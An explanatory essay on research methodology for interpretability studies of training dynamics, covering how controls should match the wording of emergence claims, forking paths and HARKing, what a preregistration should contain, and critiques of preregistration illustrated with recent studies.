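If the researcher claims only that the model agrees correctly from step 2,000 onwards, the claim doesn't involve the head, so the controls on ablation and attention are unnecessary. The researcher also doesn't need to rule out general improvement, because it is compatible with the claim. The researcher still needs conflict items, an n-gram baseline, held-out words and a continuous measure of accuracy, plus several seeds if the claim is about more than one run.

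A claim that the subject's number becomes decodable concerns whether the model represents that information, not whether it uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) studied agreement in this way in public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, using crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that look for features shared between checkpoints. The main alternative explanations for such claims are word identity, flexible probes and structure that random networks already have, so the researcher needs held-out nouns, random labels and untrained networks. Ablation is necessary only if the paper also claims that the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), a position paper, makes the same distinction, and recommends that papers state the assumptions behind their interventions only if they use causal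 language.

A claim about a complete causal circuit needs more evidence. One successful example can show that three heads are enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires testing every smaller set. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He, Wu and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out all single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all pairs. Researchers who don't need the smallest circuit can avoid nearly all of these interventions by not claiming to have found it.

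The point in training at which a claim is tested also matters. In one Pythia-160M run, accuracy at identifying which person in a sentence receives something stayed between 94 and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found grew from one head to five. Testing a circuit claim only at the end of that run would provide little evidence about the circuit at onset.

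With a large public model, the researcher may have one run, few checkpoints and no way to retrain. The sign test and the suppression experiment are impossible in that case, and the claim must be limited to "in this run, between these two checkpoints". Conflict items, random heads and swaps of a head's output still work. A well-placed checkpoint can also show which of two events came first. Howe found that OLMo-2 at 1 billion tokens already had a previous-token head but no advantage from copying. The advantage had appeared by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens. The previous-token head therefore came first in that run, although the length of the gap is almost unknown. Retraining a small model can show whether suppressing a head delays agreement in that model, but applying the result to the large model requires a further assumption.

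### Two attempts at a standard

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a standard called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the mechanism and test it on models they haven't examined. They then intervene on the mechanism, using controls and several doses. Finally, they check whether the claim holds in new conditions without adjusting any settings.

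Bugaud tried this on a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple kind of recurrent network. Predictions for 300 new networks scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 393 controlled changes to the weights had the expected effect, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their thresholds, so the procedure can rule hypotheses out.

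For the verb head, a researcher could use five seeds to learn how soon agreement emerges after the head does, then predict when agreement will emerge in the other five. After the interventions, they could test other sentence structures with the same pass marks. The framework's main limitation is that it applies to populations of models. Training 300 small recurrent networks takes little compute, but nobody can train 300 large language models. Researchers also still have to think of the rival explanations that the controls should address.

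In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the research community to set the standard. They propose a shared platform for critiques, replications and negative results, which researchers would use to develop and continually revise guidelines. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, and alert everyone relying on the claim if one of them failed.

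In one imaginary example, auditors examine a study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. They approve the data, the altered prompts and the baselines, and they reproduce the main plots. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the opposite effect. The central claim fails because of this one problem, as it would under a rule that every control must pass.

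The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues say they haven't gathered users for it. Their current guidelines are general (one is to test a method on random models) and let the researcher choose the pass marks. Bugaud's proposal is more specific, but its published test covers one mechanism in small networks. Neither proposal directly addresses when a mechanism emerges.

### Rivals that nobody listed

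Passing all the controls doesn't prove a claim, because no researcher can list every rival explanation. Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how the same kind of network worked. A third study found that both were partly right. Controls designed to choose between the first two accounts could have missed that possibility.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the researcher initially gives the claim a 40% probability, the listed rivals 40% together, and something unlisted 20%. The claim would pass all six controls 53% of the time if it were true, and 5% of the time if a listed rival were true. If an unlisted explanation were true, the claim might pass 30% of the time, since nobody designed the controls to detect that explanation. After the claim passes, its probability rises to 73% and that of the listed rivals falls to 7%,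 but the probability of something unlisted barely changes, at 21%.

Most of the remaining doubt then concerns explanations that nobody has considered, and repeating the same six controls would do little to reduce it. It would help more to ask a sceptical colleague for a seventh rival explanation, or to use controls that test many rivals at once. For instance, a comparison with random heads tests every explanation under which the choice of head makes no difference, including those nobody has thought of.

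### Room for exploratory work

Requiring every control from the start would stop a lot of useful research. Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one head for the final Pythia-1B. They added some neurons by hand, removed others whose absence made little difference, and acknowledged that this involved several judgement calls. They then tested the circuit on other sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia, where its necessity ranged from 67 to 86%. If they had needed a complete set of controls before starting, they might never have found the circuit.

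Lan and colleagues answer the worry that standards would restrict creativity by proposing minimal guidelines, each with a justification, that researchers can revise or drop. They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by arguing that early drafts would reveal disagreements while there is still time to organise the work. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on reviewers not treating the minimal guidelines as a checklist.

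A better safeguard is to match the controls to the wording of the claim. A researcher with only a rising curve and a promising head can publish both as an observation after a quick test on conflict items and a comparison with random heads. The researcher needs to retrain ten seeds only to claim that the model learned agreement because of the head. When a claim fails, the report should name the control it failed and give the effect size, because with 53% power nearly half of all true claims will fail at least one control.

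## Fixing controls and pass marks in advance

A researcher who picks the head, the measure and the dating rule after seeing the curves can often make a false claim pass good controls. Preregistration can prevent this. Before seeing the data, researchers write down their predictions, measures, controls and pass marks, and store a dated copy that others can check later.

### How many dates one study can yield

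The model in the verb-head example has 144 heads. The researcher could measure a head's attention to the subject, its necessity or its sufficiency. They could apply any of six onset rules, smooth the curve or not, and use simple sentences, sentences with a phrase before the verb, or both. That makes 144 × 3 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 15,552 possible dates, and still 108 if the researcher chooses the head in advance.

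Many of these dates would be close together, but even a little variation makes a chance match more likely. If a head has nothing to do with agreement and its date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 5,000 steps, a single date has a 20% chance of falling between steps 1,000 and 2,000, as the claim requires. If the 108 analyses vary only as much as five independent ones would, the chance that at least one date falls in that range is 67%.

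The apparent size of a jump can also depend on which steps researchers use to estimate typical variation. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and identified the neurons that mattered most for each of 14 tasks at every step. Between steps 79 and 80, the overlap between the neurons for two grammar tasks rose by 0.154. That rise was 20.4 times the typical variation between steps if they estimated the variation from the quiet first 17 steps, but only 6.2 times if they used the whole run. They report both figures and admit that they had earlier mistakenly relied on one.

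In ordinary prediction tasks, the choice of what to measure can also change how well a model appears to perform. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts how widely people will share a social media post. Its accuracy is close to 100% when predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because very few posts do. The same model explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of re-posts.

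### Reasonable choices that depend on the data

Researchers can run into this problem without trying many analyses, as Gelman and Loken argue in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). They imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one test and has a sensible reason for it, but different data would have led to a different test.

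Gelman and Loken write the test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about how to analyse it. The p-value has its usual meaning if the researcher fixes φ before seeing the data. If φ depends on the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)), and the p-value is too small.

Suppose a researcher looks at two independent sets of sentences, then tests only the one with the larger difference. If there is no real effect, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% instead of 5%, the same as if the researcher had tested both sets and reported the better result.

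A faulty late checkpoint creates this kind of choice in a training study. A researcher who sees the outlier may sensibly date the onset to when the score reaches half its final value, when they would otherwise have used half its maximum. Gelman and Loken add that such choices matter less when effects are large and measurements precise. The steep rise in Pythia's previous-token score would appear under almost any choice of analysis, but a finding that one event came 200 steps before another might depend on that choice.

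Hypotheses can depend on the data too. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", for presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come first. A researcher who sees a head's score jump at step 1,400 might write that theory predicts a jump near the end of warm-up. The jump would then seem to support the theory, even though the prediction was written to fit the jump and could not have failed.

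### What a registration should contain

A registration for the verb head could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice of head | In each seed, the head with the highest sufficiency at step 2,000 on one set of sentences, with a separate set for all later tests |
| Onset rule | The first of three consecutive checkpoints with sufficiency above 50%, without smoothing |
| Measures | Necessity, sufficiency and agreement accuracy, with the code that computes them |
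| Controls and pass marks | The six controls already chosen, all of which must pass |
| Seeds | Ten listed seeds that nobody has examined, with none added later |
| Validity gates | A seed counts only if its final agreement accuracy is at least 80%, and there is no verdict with fewer than nine such seeds |
| Result that would sink the claim | An onset outside steps 1,000 to 2,000 in at least two seeds, or a failure on any control |

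The first row gives a procedure instead of a head's number, because the same mechanism can form in different heads in different seeds.

The details matter most for results close to a boundary. *Natural Ungrokking* fixed a rule for deciding whether a model had kept the pronoun rule. It smoothed accuracy over three checkpoints and took the mean of the last tenth of the evaluations as the final value. A model had learned the pronoun rule if its smoothed accuracy ever reached 0.8, and had lost it if its final value was then 0.6 or below. One web run ended at 0.770, which someone could easily have called survival after the fact, but the fixed rule did not count it as survival.

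Researchers who take a pass mark from a null distribution should specify which statistic of that distribution they will use. Xu compared the 99th percentile and the maximum of the null scores over about 140,000 training steps. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, so one threshold could serve for every checkpoint. The maximum was unstable because it depends on a single extreme score.

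Validity gates specify when the data can't be used to test a claim. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, registered a test across ten runs, but faulty software had recorded a value of exactly zero for three of them. The researchers reported the test as not evaluable and didn't replace it with one that happened to pass. Their plan covered missed thresholds but not failed measurements, so they had to decide how to extend it after the fault appeared, which a validity gate written beforehand would have avoided.

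The result chosen in advance to refute a claim should be one that could plausibly occur. *Natural Ungrokking* registered that its theory of which rules survive would be refuted if the two rules with the least support survived while the two with the most support collapsed. This did not happen, but both of the theory's ordinary predictions failed. The condition was so extreme that a theory could escape refutation even if almost none of its predictions were correct.

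### Showing which came first

Many researchers register a study by saving a text file in a code repository. Each saved change, called a commit, has a date and an identifier computed from the contents. The identifier reveals any later change to the file, but the date comes from the author's own computer, whose clock the author can set to any time. A reader therefore needs a copy that someone else dated.

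In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), the author published a signed label for the registration on GitHub before the first main run. The author acknowledges that GitHub's clock was the only one they didn't control. An AI assistant had prepared the text, and the author read the final version only after the runs. That doesn't affect the date, but the person responsible for the predictions should read them before the data arrive. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), which trains networks on wiring maps of fly brains, instead used Zenodo, a public archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

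A registered prediction and its result also need separate commits, so that the repository shows which came first. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) lists two successful predictions that first appeared in the repository together with their scores. The paper states that the repository can't establish their order, and that no claim in its main text depends on either prediction.

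Researchers sometimes need to change a plan. Readers can treat a dated amendment as part of the registration if the researchers added it before seeing the data it concerns, but a later amendment is only an explanation of what they did.

Adding seeds after a disappointing result is a tempting change to the plan, and it makes a pass more likely. *Natural Ungrokking* required a behaviour to appear in at least two of three seeds. A behaviour that occurs in half of all runs will pass this test 50% of the time. If researchers may add two seeds after a failure and then accept three out of five, it will pass 59% of the time. The study's rules therefore forbade adding seeds once anyone had read a verdict.

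The researchers also set aside three seeds for replication before training on them. They trained 18 runs on these seeds without evaluating any, and registered two predictions to score once, with the finished code. The runs took about 8 of the project's roughly 36 hours of GPU training time. Reserving seeds protects against choices the researchers made on the first three without noticing, but not against a fault in code that both sets share. For the experiments with edited training text, the researchers partly addressed that risk by writing a second scoring program from the preregistration alone and requiring the two programs to agree on artificial results first.

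A researcher could also choose convenient seeds before registering. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), a study of how networks generalise, computed its seeds from a text string committed in advance and excluded every seed used during development. This works as long as the author didn't try several strings first.

### Registering a study of public checkpoints

Public checkpoints are a problem for preregistration because others may already have published curves measured on them. Anyone who follows the field knows that induction appears in Pythia by about step 1,000, so registering that as a prediction would not be a real test.

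A registration can still help if the researcher lists every relevant curve they have seen, including those in other people's papers, and predicts something that nobody has measured. *Natural Ungrokking* did this by fixing a set of new test items and four predictions before scoring public Pythia and OLMo checkpoints. Two predictions passed and two failed.

A researcher could also develop the method on three of Pythia's ten published seeds, freeze the code, and run it once on the other seven. Success would show that the researcher hadn't tuned the method to three particular runs. It would be weaker evidence than success on a new model, because many changes in Pythia happen at nearly the same step in every seed.

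Hofman and colleagues gave people a dataset with the outcome columns shuffled, to let them see how each variable was distributed but not which variables were related. A researcher could adapt this method by having a colleague shuffle the step numbers of a set of checkpoints. The researcher could then check the range and noise of a measure without seeing when it rises.

### A registration that produced no verdict

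The records in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026) show the benefits and limits of planning. Opus and Lu trained 64 small networks on addition modulo 113, with 16 seeds in each of four settings, to find out whether the pattern of similarities between separately trained networks changes when the networks grok.

Opus and Lu caught one mistake while writing the registration. Their first draft measured how often two networks gave the same answer. But two networks that are each right on 99% of the questions must agree on at least 98%, so this score would be high after grokking, no matter what the networks had learned. Opus and Lu replaced it with a comparison of the weights. They committed the plan at 18:15 on 22 August 2026, the last network finished training at 00:10, and the first comparisons were ready at 02:59. They amended the plan in two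 more commits later that morning, when the data already existed.

Comparing two networks' weights is difficult because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a program first has to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. Under the preregistered rule, the results counted only if 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic gave the same answer to within one part in a million. The answers differed by more than that, so the registered outcome was "undetermined".

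An audit then found a worse fault. The program reordered the weights but not the biases, the constants added to each neuron's input, so it changed what the network computed. The positive control did not reveal this because it used the same program both to scramble and to unscramble a network, which produces a perfect match whatever the fault.

Other parts of the plan went wrong. Several registered controls never ran, and the program saved the two key checkpoints 499 and 999 epochs late. Opus and Lu ran their registered check of the main test's power only after seeing the results, and the test detected none of the simulated changes. On the real data, the test's interval included zero, which Opus and Lu call uninformative rather than evidence that nothing changes during grokking.

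### A criterion for what networks represent

In June 2026 a researcher reported on two sets of predictions, committed before training, about which properties a transformer represents. Earlier studies had shown that a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board. The researcher proposed a necessity criterion to explain when this happens: a property is present in the residual stream if and only if predicting the next token requires it.

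The study covered seven kinds of data, including Othello games, Bach's music, city routes and flight records, with networks of 0.27 to 13 million parameters. For each kind, the researcher trained networks on three corpora: the real data, a version with tokens shuffled within each sequence, and a version with tokens shuffled across the whole corpus. Shuffling within sequences keeps the tokens that occur together but destroys their order, while shuffling across the corpus keeps only their overall frequencies. If a probe scores 85% on the real data and 80% on data shuffled within sequences, most of its success comes from which tokens are present.

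The music results show how the two shuffles separate these sources of information. Networks trained on real music chose a next pitch within seven semitones 96% of the time, compared with 64% after shuffling within pieces and 56% after shuffling across the corpus.

The first registered test used mazes. To predict the next step of a path, a network needs the current position and the goal, but not the starting cell, so the criterion implied that the trained network would not represent the starting cell. The researcher set a pass mark that allowed a probe for the starting cell to be at most 10 percentage points more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one. The actual difference was 15.2 percentage points.

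The researcher then weakened the hypothesis. Usefulness for prediction was still supposed to be the main influence, but attention might also carry early tokens forward whether or not they were useful. This revised version gave two new predictions about the log of a web server, committed before the researcher had downloaded the data:

| Property | Prediction | Gain over an untrained network | Result |
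|---|---|---|---|
| Starting cell of a maze | Absent: at most 0.10 | 0.152 | Failed |
| Size category of a session's first request | Present: at least 0.10 | 0.168 | Passed |
| Number of large responses so far | Absent: at most 0.10 | 0.291, or 0.220 after the position control | Failed |

The number of large responses tends to grow during a session, so a probe could estimate it from position alone, and training sharpens a network's representation of position. After seeing the result, the researcher controlled for this by comparing sessions at the same position and by removing whatever position could predict. A control added afterwards is normally suspicious, but this one was more likely to rescue the prediction than to harm it. With the control, the gain still exceeded the pass mark.

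Only the narrower claim that networks carry early tokens forward survived. The researcher counted two successes for it, but the maze result had suggested the idea, so only the result for the first request was a real prediction. The researcher gave the claim about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it.

The maze and web-log tests also lacked a good validity gate. For several other kinds of data, the researcher had checked that the network chose valid next steps, but for these two, the researcher checked only how well the networks predicted tokens overall. On the web log, networks trained on real and shuffled data predicted tokens about equally well, which leaves some doubt about how much the networks trained on real data had learned from the order of requests.

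The study tests the conditions under which representations form. It doesn't show when they form during training, because all these probes used trained networks. To show when a representation of the starting cell emerges, the study would need to run the same probe at many checkpoints and fix the rule for identifying onset beforehand.

### Falsification cards

Li and Li keep a different kind of record, a set of eleven "falsification cards" that each give a hypothesis, the strongest evidence against it and a verdict. One hypothesis was that the jumps in overlap replace the neurons used for a task. They defined replacement as fewer than 50% of the neurons remaining from one step to the next, and the lowest figure on that card was 72.7%. On another card, they reject the idea that the first jump is irreversible, because in one run the overlap fell back to 0.19 and later recovered to 0.30.

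Cards like these make negative results easy to find and stop researchers from quietly bringing back a failed hypothesis. But a card written after the result can't show that the threshold was set beforehand. Li and Li identify only the last card as preregistered. Its hypothesis was that the learning of a task the model learned late would be spread across the network. All three predictions failed, and the task formed its own weak group of neurons in layers 1 to 3.

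They have also registered tests for a model with 2.8 billion parameters but have no measurements yet. For tasks about physics, they say in advance how they will interpret each main combination of results, such as learning without an increase in overlap. The pass mark for a jump is easier to meet, requiring a lasting change of at least five times the variation in the quiet early period. In the 410-million-parameter run, that would be a change of about 0.038, only 1.5 times the typical variation over the whole run.

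Records are also useful only if they are kept. Li and Li stored digital fingerprints of their result files, but they report that two sets of audit files cited in their analyses are missing.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Preregistration spread through medicine, psychology and economics before machine-learning researchers took much interest in it. Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a stricter version in 2020 and 2021, in which reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments. Other fields call this format a registered report. It also reduces the pressure to find a positive result, but requires reviewers willing to judge a plan.

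In 2023, Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter, two-part preregistration form. Researchers fill in the first part before training, giving the question, the data, the measures of success and the models they will compare. They fill in the second after tuning the model and before testing it, stating what has changed and whether they have already accessed the test data in any way. Hofman and colleagues suggest that a dated commit could serve as the registration.

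They tried the form with six PhD students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student wanted to register two definitions of the problem, and several had to be reminded to commit to one plan. Five of the six saw benefits. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described going back to the test data, which the form was supposed to prevent. With six students and no comparison group, the trial is better evidence of how people misunderstand the form than of whether it improves results.

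By 2026, several studies of training had adopted the practice. *Natural Ungrokking* reported all 42 of its predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. Howe tested a fixed forecasting rule once on each of two new configurations.

### Rubin's objection

Rubin argues that preregistration often doesn't help readers judge the severity of a test. Suppose someone runs three tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that succeeded. On Mayo's account of severity, the chance of at least one false alarm was 14%, and readers could learn this from a registration listing all three tests. On Popper's account, it doesn't matter how the researcher chose the hypothesis and the evidence, so readers can assess the reported test by itself and rely on other scientists to criticise it.

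This is right about Popper's formula, but readers still need to know what the evidence is. It is unsurprising that one of 144 heads has a high score, but much more surprising if that head was named beforehand. A complete and honest report would state whether it was, and a registration lets readers check.

Rubin also argues that nobody can calculate the true rate of false alarms when a researcher is willing to change a registered plan. Suppose a researcher registers a test that assumes two groups have equal variance, finds that they don't, and switches to a better test. Other samples would have prompted other changes, and nobody can count all the tests that might have been run. In surveys Rubin cites, between 59% and 93% of preregistered psychology studies departed from their plans, as did 84% of those in neuroscience.

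The psychologist Daniël Lakens replies that other researchers can judge a deviation by checking whether different defensible analyses give the same result. Rubin objects that this still leaves out the analyses that other samples would have required. He accepts that, on Mayo's account, preregistration helps when researchers treat the procedure as fixed.

Rubin's conclusion seems too strong for emergence claims. Even when a false-alarm rate is hard to calculate, it can be much lower than the rate after an unrestricted search through 15,552 dates. Researchers can also register foreseeable changes, such as which test to use if the groups have unequal variances, so the number of possible tests is known. Or they can use a validity gate, which withdraws a verdict without substituting a new test.

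Even so, training studies don't reliably follow their plans. The fly-brain study trained its networks for four times as many updates as planned because the pilot networks had learned too little. It also never ran several of its registered null models beyond the pilot. It disclosed these changes, so readers can see that the missing null models leave some rival explanations untested.

Rubin also warns that people may keep using a registered method after finding a better one. In the trial by Hofman and colleagues, one student had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean, later decided the most common answer would be better, but used the mean anyway. The student could have reported both analyses, with the registered one first.

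### Weak theories, pilots and easy marks

Critics including Aba Szollosi and Chris Donkin argue that preregistration does nothing about weak theory, which they consider the larger problem. A theory that predicts only that a head's score will rise during training will pass a registered test as easily as an unregistered one. Hofman and colleagues accept that preregistration doesn't solve this. It can still make a precise theory's failures harder to explain away, as it did for the necessity criterion.

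Pilot runs weaken a registration if the researcher counts them again as evidence. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of abilities that models lose during fine-tuning, six of the eight main seeds were unseen when the plan was frozen. If the direction of each seed's effect were a fair coin toss, the probability that all eight would match a direction named in advance is 0.4%. For the six unseen seeds alone, it is 1.6%. Pilots are still worth running because they reveal broken code and tasks that a network can't learn. Researchers can run them on separate seeds and describe what they found.

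Lenient pass marks are harder to spot, because a precise number looks demanding. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks for claiming a complete explanation of a small transformer. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering each component. The planned prediction method gave correlations from −0.63 to 0.59 across five seeds. McCann replaced it with a method that is mathematically guaranteed to match the measurement apart from rounding, and the correlations rose above 0.999.

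McCann acknowledges that this pass means little. The result was certain to meet another pass mark, because the supposed explanation was a rewritten copy of the network's own weights. The only demanding mark for a single network concerned its behaviour, and the result missed it by a factor of 1.74. The paper lists a change to the training penalty as its only deviation from the original plan, but it also replaced the prediction method and the planned kind of explanation.

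Researchers can detect unsuitable pass marks by running the whole test on two artificial cases before freezing the plan, one without the mechanism and one containing it at the smallest strength that would matter. The mark is too lenient if the first case usually passes, and the test is too weak if the second usually fails, as Opus and Lu discovered too late. The registration can include both pass rates.

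### What a fixed test leaves open

A dated plan prevents researchers from quietly changing a test if readers compare the plan with the paper, but researchers can still change how they interpret the result. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of what a single training example contributes, registered a comparison between true and false passages. After seeing the result, the researchers reinterpreted it as a comparison between attested and fabricated passages, without changing the measure or the test. They disclose this, so readers can treat the original comparison as registered in advance and the new interpretation as a hypothesis.

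Registering a control also doesn't make it suitable. If the researcher in the verb-head study registers only a comparison with untrained networks, general improvement alone will produce a pass at the predicted time. Registration can't fix a hidden fault in a control either, such as the one in the unscrambling test that Opus and Lu used.

Criticizing the protocol before training can help with this. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* used a separate AI model to attack its protocol, treated the model's written rulings as binding, and started training only after the reviewer approved. The paper includes all five original rulings, so readers can judge how demanding the review was. The review missed a problem with a denominator, which had to be corrected after the evaluations had run, before the program could give a verdict.
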